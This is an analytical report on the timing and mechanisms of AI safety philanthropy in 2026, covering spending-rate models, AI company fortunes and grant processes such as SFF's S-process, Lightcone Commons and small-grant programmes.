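### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict its form. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

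Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. Correcting a field's direction does more good while most of its work still lies ahead, and training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too fast could make a movement lose its values or collapse. He was least sure about serial depth, the number of steps that researchers have to complete one after another. Research with many such steps has to start early, because hiring more people at the end won't shorten it much.

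Ord guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median estimate in a survey of experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to direction, skills and growth, with more research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so even on Ord's original schedule, donors should now be paying for more research on specific risks.

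Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that nobody knows the deadline. If AI arrives early, only people working today can prepare for it. If it arrives late, many more people will have had time to help. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of early-AI work / value of later-AI work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

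The subscript 1 stands for early AI and 2 for later AI. Here p is the probability of each, n is how well today's work fits the problem people will face, and r is the total work each problem will have received by the time AI arrives. The r is in the denominator because returns are logarithmic.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt estimates of the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work on early AI about three times as valuable as work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work attracts more work until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was three times as much for later AI. The result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early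 AI. The individual estimates varied so much that swapping one researcher's for another's could reverse the answer.

The most outdated estimate is 0.22, which treats arrival by 2035 as less than a quarter as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. If the two were equally likely and nothing else changed, the answers would be 15 and 3, and both would favour work on early AI. But researchers have since done a great deal of work on systems like today's, which lowers the value of adding more.

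In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, has an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He suspects that people in the field now undervalue projects that take five years or more.

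One reader replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years. The reader also thought that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. In August 2026 Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median estimate was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

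### A model of the best annual rate

Ord ended his 2014 essay by suggesting that quantitative models might help. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a detailed one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the model, one funder controls all the money meant for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. Each year the funder spends x on research and z on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The funder's money, M, therefore grows at the interest rate r and shrinks with spending:

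dM/dt = r · M − x − z

The spending builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I. With Cook's best guesses for the constants, these change as follows:

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 · R

dI/dt = c · z^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25 · I

The exponents on x and z produce diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more new research. Existing research loses 3% of its value each year as AI changes, and influence loses 25%. Influence is easier to gain for a funder who already has some, which explains the factor I^0.3, but it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The factor c, which represents this competition, starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02.

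Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l · (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance, so it represents the difficulty of the problem, and l sets how steeply the chance rises near that point. The funder then weights the chance of success in each year by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives in that year, and takes off 2% a year for other disasters that might make the work pointless:

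U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

A program searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. The table gives roughly what share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Cook and Corlouer's figures for the hard cases vary by a few points within their post.

| Median arrival of AGI | Easy problem | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
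| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders spend no more than 3% a year and concluded that they should spend at least 5%. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, because funders have no time to save up for a bigger effort, but more slowly if AGI is decades away. In that case, early spending would barely raise the chance of success, while savings could grow until they were large enough to raise it substantially.

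The exponent of 0.3 explains much of the preference for starting early. A funder who saves ten years' research budget and spends it all in one year gets only twice as much research as from a single year's budget. Spreading the same money over ten years produces ten times as much, before subtracting any research that goes out of date. If spending quickly is less wasteful than the exponent implies, a funder who saves loses less research than the model predicts.

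These percentages date from October 2022. The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was then 2040, so the table's middle row was the natural one to use. Many people would now choose a row nearer the top, although Ord wouldn't. The funder in the model starts with $4 billion, a figure based on the combined wealth of donors linked to effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company failed within three weeks of the post's publication. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that the money would at first grow by 20% a year.

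The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Money is also remarkably effective in the model. In the standard case, starting with 50% more money raises U from 0.32 to 0.39, and nobody has evidence that the extra $2 billion would make so much difference. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that other people pay for. This matters more now than it did in 2022, because AI companies and governments now pay for much of the research on safety.

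An EA Forum post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, describes a simpler model in which the best spending rate stays below 5% a year even if AGI is likely to come soon. The post doesn't claim the model is correct. In both models, earlier arrival generally calls for faster spending, but a funder can't use either one to decide whether to spend 5% or 25% a year.

### The case for patience

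The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for giving later. He argues that donors can often achieve more by investing their money and letting better-informed people choose the causes later (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more good*). Trammell accepts that the money might be lost or that later trustees might have different values, but he thinks the gains from waiting outweigh these risks.

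Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts with a single spender whose money earns a return r and who gives less weight to later years at a rate δ. The best fraction of the money to spend each year is

α = (r · γ − r + δ) / γ

where γ measures how quickly returns to spending diminish. With logarithmic returns γ is 1 and the formula reduces to α = δ. A donor who discounts the future by 2% a year should spend 2% of the money a year, whatever it earns. One who gives later years equal weight has no best schedule, because waiting longer always looks better.

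An AI deadline gives even a very patient donor a reason to discount. If safety results add up over time and money has no use once transformative AI arrives, each year's chance of arrival acts as a discount rate in the formula. Ord's one in five chance of arrival within five years comes to about 4.5% a year. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance by the end of the current American presidential term and 35% in the next, or roughly 12% to 15% a year. With logarithmic returns, the donor would also spend those percentages of the money each year.

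The best time to spend also depends on whether other donors support the same cause. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, impatient donors fund everything at first and patient donors fund everything later. The impatient donors gain by moving first, because they can spend quickly knowing that someone else will cover the later years. A similar division could arise between AI safety donors who care equally about the future but disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in the 2040s could save and leave current funding to donors who expect it by 2030.

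The single funder in Cook and Corlouer's model never faces this choice. The real situation lies between the two models, with one dominant funder and many smaller ones. A small donor who would rather fund research in the 2030s can reasonably assume that others will fund it in 2027.

Trammell's model has no final date, so a patient donor always has a chance to spend later. In AI safety that chance may never come, so Trammell's argument is weaker here than for causes such as global health. It is still relevant to rules that force donors to spend. American law sets no deadline for giving away money in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors choose the grants later. A bill introduced in 2021 would have set one. In Trammell's model, a small donor who is much more patient than everyone else would find a minimum spending rate almost as bad as losing the whole budget.

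### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to KSL's copy of the same Associated Press story. That sum is about 60 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

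The pledges are public promises and don't appear to be legally binding. Their value also depends on Anthropic's share price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated they were worth $37.8 billion. Their value has roughly tripled since then and could fall just as fast.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the fund will be a limited liability company, wholly owned by Anthropic, that can give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It suggests the fund could, for example, respond to AI's effects on jobs, a problem to which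 it has already committed $200 million. It says that its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, so outside safety researchers shouldn't count on much of the $75 billion.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees could give large sums as well, and about half already take part in its donation-matching programme. Completed gifts are final, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may choose to wait longer. Transformer reported early in 2026 that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many staff thought the company was undervalued.

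The OpenAI Foundation already owns about 26% of OpenAI. Olson values this stake at $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at $250 million, which is between 0.1% and 0.2% of the stake's value. The foundation may be reluctant to sell shares quickly because it also appoints OpenAI's board.

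Very little of this money is reserved for AI safety. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon give to a savings programme for American children. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would equal everything the main funders expect to give in 2026.

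### Why expected money favours giving sooner

Jeff Kaufman, who runs the detection programme at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, considered in December 2025 how a possible Anthropic listing should affect when donors give. According to Transformer, he reasoned that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars are worth more before it arrives. This follows from logarithmic returns, under which each extra dollar does less good as total funding grows.

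Kaufman's argument works only if a year's delay matters. Suppose a research group lacks money in 2026, gets it from an Anthropic employee in 2027 and then does exactly the same work. A small donor who funded the group in 2026 would have brought the research forward by a year but added no new research. Kaufman's conclusion is much stronger if the group would have disbanded without the earlier money, or would have used the extra year to grow.

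Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, so money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones, so this year it raised money for a supply chain that could provide many more of them.

Coefficient Giving has acted on this view. Most of the grants above $20 million that its global catastrophic risks team has made date from 2026. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety this year, which is about a tenth of Moskovitz's fortune, judging from Transformer's estimate early in 2026. However, some of the grants cover several years, and the comparison leaves out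 the Anthropic shares that he and Tuna moved into a nonprofit in 2025. A tenth is close to what Cook and Corlouer's funder would spend on a medium problem with AGI expected around 2040 or 2050.

Kaufman's argument becomes weaker for everyone else as large funders give money faster. The main funders' giving has risen steeply in 2026, so some of the money he anticipated has already arrived from other sources. His advice now applies best to work that large funders can't or won't support.

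Preparing for a windfall is also risky because the money may not come. In 2022 organisations made plans around FTX money that then disappeared. Kaufman points out that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't have to be returned, even if the whole industry collapsed. But an organisation that had doubled its staff because it expected those donations would still have to lay people off.

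### Reasons to hold back

The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he estimates that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current budget by the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the current budget a year and Manifund's is between 9% and 15%.

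MacAskill expects investments in AI to earn very high returns in the next few years. Manifund accepts that they might, but replies that philanthropic funding will grow even faster. Most future donors who believe in rapid AI progress already own AI shares. If those shares triple, a donor who saved will have three times as much money, but so will the other donors who own them.

An investment with a high average return may also grow more slowly than that return suggests, because long-run growth is roughly the average yearly return minus half the variance. If a broad share index has long-run growth of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 15%, an AI portfolio with the same average return and twice the standard deviation grows by only 1.6%. AI shares do have one advantage for a safety donor, because they should return the most if AI advances quickly, when the money is most urgently needed.

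One critic in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that money spent later will matter far less, however much it earns in the meantime, because by then either humanity will have lost or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. The critic adds that investing in AI speeds up the danger. This objection applies more to financing a young company than to buying listed shares from another investor, since the company receives nothing from such a sale. The critic may also underestimate later opportunities. If AI systems can do useful safety research by then, a dollar might buy much more of it than it does today.

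A donor who expects low investment returns may still want to spend slowly to avoid waste. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient Giving says that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. When a field's budget triples in a year, evaluators have less time for each proposal and organisations hire in a hurry. Money that a donor saves instead of spending badly can still fund a better project later, unless AI advances too quickly for that project to help.

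### A worked example: $1 million

Suppose a donor has $1 million at the end of 2026 and can give it immediately or at the end of 2029. If the money earns a return r each year, other people's giving grows by g each year, and q is the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, waiting is as good as giving now

q × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))³ million dollars

This assumes that returns are logarithmic in each year's total funding and that money has no use after transformative AI arrives. The table shows results for a 10% chance of arrival within three years, which matches Ord's forecast, and for a 30% chance, which is close to the view of the reader who disagreed with him.

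| Chance of arrival by end of 2029 | Yearly return | Other funding stays flat | Grows 20% a year | Grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $1.04m | $0.60m | $0.31m |
| 10% | 20% | $1.56m | $0.90m | $0.46m |
| 10% | 40% | $2.47m | $1.43m | $0.73m |
| 30% | 5% | $0.81m | $0.47m | $0.24m |
| 30% | 20% | $1.21m | $0.70m | $0.36m |
| 30% | 40% | $1.92m | $1.11m | $0.57m |

Waiting is better wherever the figure is above $1 million. Over this range, the growth of other funding affects the value of waiting more than the arrival date does. At a 20% return, going from flat funding to 50% annual growth cuts that value by 70%, while raising the chance of arrival from 10% to 30% cuts it by 22%. Growth of 50% a year would be slow compared with 2026, but few fields keep growing that fast for three years.

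Waiting could still be the better choice if the donor learns more in the meantime. With a 10% chance of arrival, a 5% return and 20% growth, waiting is worth $0.60 million, so the donor's later grants would have to be about 1.7 times as effective to make up the difference. Ord's tenfold gain from better targeting would be more than enough, but he was considering a wait of decades. The improvement over three years may be smaller, unless the donor is new to the field.

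The table treats each year's opportunities as separate. In Cotton-Barratt's approach, only the total work done before AI arrives matters, which changes the result. Suppose the field's cumulative spending will have doubled if AI arrives by the end of 2029 and will have grown tenfold if it arrives later. A dollar given now would do five times as much good in the early case as in the late one, while a donor who waits would give too late to help in the early case. With a 30% chance of early arrival and a 20% return, waiting is worth $0.55 million, compared with $1.21 million in the table when other funding stays flat. With a 10% chance, it is worth $1.11 million, so a donor who shares Ord's forecast could still reasonably wait.

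For a donor who is sure where to give $1 million, seeing how much Anthropic's employees give is a poor reason to wait until spring 2027. If the employees give generously, the $1 million will have lost some of its value by then, and if they don't, giving it in 2026 would have worked at least as well. A donor with $1 million also doesn't need to spread it over several years to avoid diminishing returns, unlike Cook and Corlouer's funder, because it is only about 0.05% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

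## How grants are chosen

A donor who decides to give now still has to find recipients or someone to choose them. Most of the largest AI safety funders look for recipients themselves. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation has no way for safety researchers to apply, and the Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't reply to most of them. Longview Philanthropy finds grants through its own research, apart from occasional calls for proposals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time member of staff, has no application form. Researchers unknown to these funders depend on open programmes, most of which make much smaller grants.

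### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker investigates a possible grant, often suggests changes to the plan, and recommends an amount. In 2026 the organisation reduced the number of approvals required, so a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the investigator. It also shortened its investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. As an example, it cites a grant it approved in 12 days for a mathematicians' institute that Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

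Some Coefficient Giving grants begin with an application. Under its current call for training programmes, events and similar projects, it promises applicants a decision within three months. Other grants renew funding for organisations it already supports. Staff now encourage the strongest of these to ask for more money, for example to buy computing power or pay competitive salaries.

Staff also help create new organisations by identifying a gap, sketching a project to fill it, looking for a founder and helping that person to start. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the AI teams, wrote in May 2026 that his colleagues had moved towards this work because many gaps had attracted no good applications. His examples of what was missing included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the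 teams closed one of their calls for proposals to free up time for this work. Project Tailwind, which invites would-be founders to come forward, is part of the same effort.

The grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. The 189 that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists for 2025 averaged $1.7 million. The largest went to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Redwood Research, which pioneered the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, got more than $70 million. Epoch AI got $68 million, or about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years.

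This method depends on the time and judgement of a small staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams, so each would have to grant about $23 million on average to reach the $1 billion expected for 2026. A good project can go unfunded because nobody had time to look at it. Colleagues who share information and a view of the future also tend to make the same mistakes, as when the organisation was slow to notice that technical research had become more valuable. Requiring fewer approvals saves time, but it leaves fewer people who might stop a bad grant. The largest grants may still need more than one approval.

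### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides the decision among several part-time evaluators, called recommenders, and uses software to combine their opinions. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation", because funders and recommenders can use the software to see how the grants would change if the funder trusted different people.

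For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding, rather than proposing a grant size. The curve normally falls, because an organisation funds its best plans first. Recommenders discuss the applicants over a series of meetings and adjust their curves. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar. The recommenders then take turns giving money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. The funder makes the final decision and can change the amounts.

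Suppose a funder has $1.2 million and three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The funder values the first dollar that Ana directs at 10, Ben's at 8 and Chloe's at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 the person directs. If the software always gives the next dollar to the recommender with the highest current value, the money runs out when all three values have reached 4. Ana then directs $600,000, Ben $400,000 and Chloe $200,000.

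A research lab, a policy group and a training course have applied. The first number in the table is the value of a dollar to an applicant that has less than $300,000, and the second is the value of a dollar once the applicant has $300,000.

| Recommender | Budget | Lab | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $600,000 | 10, then 7 | 4, then 2 | 5, then 1 |
| Ben | $400,000 | 9, then 3 | 6, then 2 | 4, then 1 |
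| Chloe | $200,000 | 1, then 0 | 8, then 5 | 2, then 0 |

For simplicity, this example assumes the recommenders give in small steps proportional to their budgets, so they all finish at the same time. Ana gives only to the lab, and Chloe gives only to the policy group. Ben starts with the lab, but when it has $300,000, including $120,000 from him, its value to him drops to 3 and he switches to the policy group. Once the policy group also has $300,000, he moves to the course. The lab ends up with $720,000, the policy group with $360,000 and the course with $120,000.

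A committee that averaged the three opinions would instead have given $600,000 to the lab and $300,000 each to the policy group and the course, because everyone likes the course a little. The S-process favours applicants with one determined supporter, which suits a donor who expects a few unusual projects to produce most of the good.

SFF bases part of its recommendations on a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender who holds the average of everyone's views. In 2025, SFF had a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. MIRI received a recommendation for $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the Freedom recommenders and none from the simulated recommender. FAR AI, a technical research organisation, received one for $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender and $73,000 from the main and Freedom tracks combined.

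Recommenders can also gain by hiding their opinions. If Ben rated the lab at zero, Ana would still give it $600,000, and he could split his own money equally between the policy group and the course. The lab would lose $120,000, but Ben would actually value the gains to the other two slightly more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender in four SFF rounds, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks others would notice.

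### The 2026 SFF round

Applicants normally have to get a speculation grant before the recommenders see their applications. This is a quick grant from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, although recommenders can also add applicants without one.

About 200 proposals reached the recommenders in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, and by mid-October they totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of about $549,000. More than half of the proposals that passed the filter therefore seem to have received funding. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, making this SFF's first round with more than one funder. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

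SFF had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in the round. It had estimated $2–4 million for the Freedom track, but that track's recommenders directed $31.22 million, about half of the round's total. SFF often exceeds its estimates because funders settle the total only at the end. In 2024, for example, it expected to distribute at most $15 million and distributed $19.86 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

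SFF recommenders can choose applicants from outside their track, so the money a track directs doesn't all go to its cause. In 2025, the Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million of it went to applications aimed at freedom alone. Most of the money recommended that year went to AI, about $29 million of $34.33 million according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The organisers ask each recommender for about 30 hours. With twelve recommenders in 2026, that would be about $175,000 in grants for every hour of evaluation. Mowshowitz regularly spends longer, sometimes several times as long, and still found that nobody could keep over 200 applications in mind.

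Another 2026 recommender criticized the process at length in *SFF is very suboptimal*, published while the round was still running. The round happens once a year, and applicants wait five months for a decision, during which their plans and finances can change. The recommender also found that colleagues' curves didn't always match their opinions. One experienced colleague had drawn every curve so that funding beyond $1.7 million had no value, and changed some of them only after an argument. Nobody follows an applicant from year to year, and many recommenders are new to the work. The recommender guessed that the round would achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget, and still thought SFF did substantially more good than harm.

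Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, corrected several details in reply. It said that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that applicants in a hurry had received more than $8 million in speculation grants in April and May. It also warned that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. One reader used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where an application can exceed 100 pages, had found SFF's form much easier.

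A more serious problem concerned which grants the organisers would handle. On 9 September the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said its process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also said the company had declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI.

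For disputed cases, the company asked nine outside organisations to review between 30 and 35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company later explained that this panel could not approve or veto grants, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested it could.

On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, citing public statements he had made that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders said they wouldn't pay the rest.

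In the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded, so the organisers could not rely on a vote to stop grants they thought might do harm. Instead, they made rules during the round, after applicants and recommenders had already done much of their work.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, launched a second platform based on it in July 2026. As in SFF's version, evaluators rank projects, funders rank projects or evaluators, and funders who want to pay for the same thing share the cost "in proportion to how much money they are giving away" (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose a funder with a budget of $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder covers the last $50,000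 alone.

Most of the changes are meant to save time. The form has four required parts, and applicants can edit their answers after they submit. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, and they don't have to attend meetings. Habryka also dropped the separate tracks and the expectation that applicants get a speculation grant first. He thinks a funder who already trusts an evaluator could finish in two or three hours. One who needs to choose between evaluators should allow about ten hours, and one who wants to pick projects directly should allow about 50.

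Funders can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they promise any money. They can join or leave until the round closes, when everyone has to approve a final allocation. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from all later rounds. For urgent cases, a funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If a project that received one of these grants wins money in the next round, the first part of that money refills the budget.

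The platform charges 3% on top of each grant, and evaluators get another 2% of the money they direct. At full rates, evaluators would share about $900,000 from a $45 million round, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen confirmed by November. The payment may attract better evaluators than an unpaid role would, but it also rewards them for persuading funders, which is a somewhat different skill from choosing good projects.

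Habryka chose not to let anyone block a grant. Even if fourteen evaluators consider a project harmful, it can still receive money through the fifteenth if a funder trusts that person. Habryka can only refuse to send a payment through Lightcone's legal entities, and the funder could then pay the recipient directly. The lack of a veto avoids the uncertainty that SFF's applicants faced in 2026, but it makes each funder's judgement the only protection against a harmful project.

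It is too early to compare the results. Lightcone Commons stopped accepting applications for its first round on 23 August and planned to announce grants around 23 October. By 1 November it had not published a list of grants, although at least one recipient, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000. The organisers expected to distribute about $45 million, roughly twice their original estimate, and now hope to run a round every month.

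### Small grants and regrantors

A researcher who needs $5,000 for computing or three months' salary can't wait for a yearly round. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, makes the fastest grants. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000 each, and over the previous 17 days it made about six a day. Together they cost about a twentieth of Redwood's grant, so a funder can afford many failures at this size. BlueDot also makes larger grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity work. In September Coefficient Giving transferred its own programme for such people to BlueDot, along with money to run it.

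Manifund relies on regrantors, as the FTX Future Fund did, so no committee has to approve a project. Applicants post proposals publicly, and a regrantor or any other donor can fund them, sometimes within days. About 167 projects received an average of about $42,000 each this way in the first ten months of 2026. Readers can see who funded what and challenge it. But regrantors will hear most about projects run by people they already know, and a public page doesn't suit work that has to stay confidential.

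| Programme | Grant size | Decision time | Applicants funded, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | – |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | up to $200,000; average about $59,000 | 12 days on average | – |
| BlueDot Seed Grants, for new projects | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | – |
| Falcon Fund, run by a Manifund regrantor | mostly $25,000–$150,000 | about a week | – |
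| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first response within 21 days | – |
| grantmaking.ai, a single round in 2026 | average about $30,000 | – | 33 of 581 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | average $16,500 | – | 8 of more than 100 |

The few published acceptance rates are low. At grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, fewer than 6% of applicants received money. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, at least 58 of which got nothing. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, accepted fewer than 8% of applicants in its first round. BlueDot doesn't publish how many applications it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether it is fast because it screens efficiently or because it accepts most applications.

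SFF's speculation grants allow a rough check on quick decisions, because recommenders later examine the same organisations. In 2025, speculators had paid about $6.7 million to organisations that later received a recommendation. Of that, $590,000, or 9%, exceeded the amounts the recommenders thought appropriate. The largest excess was $150,000, for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. These numbers leave out any speculation grants to applicants the recommenders later rejected, so the true error rate is probably higher. The speculators now have a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started.

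### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For years, individuals who wanted a small grant usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. It started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. It normally made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but the public database lists only 20 for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026, although donors had never been more interested in the field.

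Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had found work that seemed more useful to them, such as Habryka's new platform. Other funders had also begun to make many similar grants, so applicants depended less on the fund than they had in 2017.

The remaining reason was that the fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants Parikh found most exciting were awkward for a charity of that kind. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics took up a lot of time and created legal and reputational risks. He noticed that he had begun to consider only grants the Centre could easily handle. He thought its caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to work under it.

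The managers could have passed the fund's name to a new team, but Parikh argued that its record reflected the judgement of particular people and that their successors should earn their own. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, accepted this reasoning in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) and decided that it couldn't apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one.

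The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and takes applications at any time. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), it expects most grants to be below $150,000 and aims to decide within six to eight weeks, though it warns applicants of delays. As of 1 November, none of its grants were public. Replacing part-time experts with full-time staff should make the fund more reliable, but Parikh worries that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work or on building organisations to form original opinions.

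### Academic calls and prizes

Academic funders usually announce a topic, a budget and a deadline, and researchers write proposals to fit. Schmidt Sciences gave more than $10 million to 27 projects this way in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Its joint call with ARIA and others for research on interacting AI agents offered up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years. Awards of this size are enough to pay a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher, and universities are used to handling them.

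A funder's conditions can exclude good applicants. AI Forge is open only to American universities. The technology charity Foresight Institute requires recipients to publish all their work openly and allows at most 10% for overheads. The data company Mercor, which has set aside $5 million for safety research, pays only institutions in the United States and Britain that don't sell AI training data. A call for proposals also limits researchers to the problems that the funder thought of in advance, often more than a year before any results.

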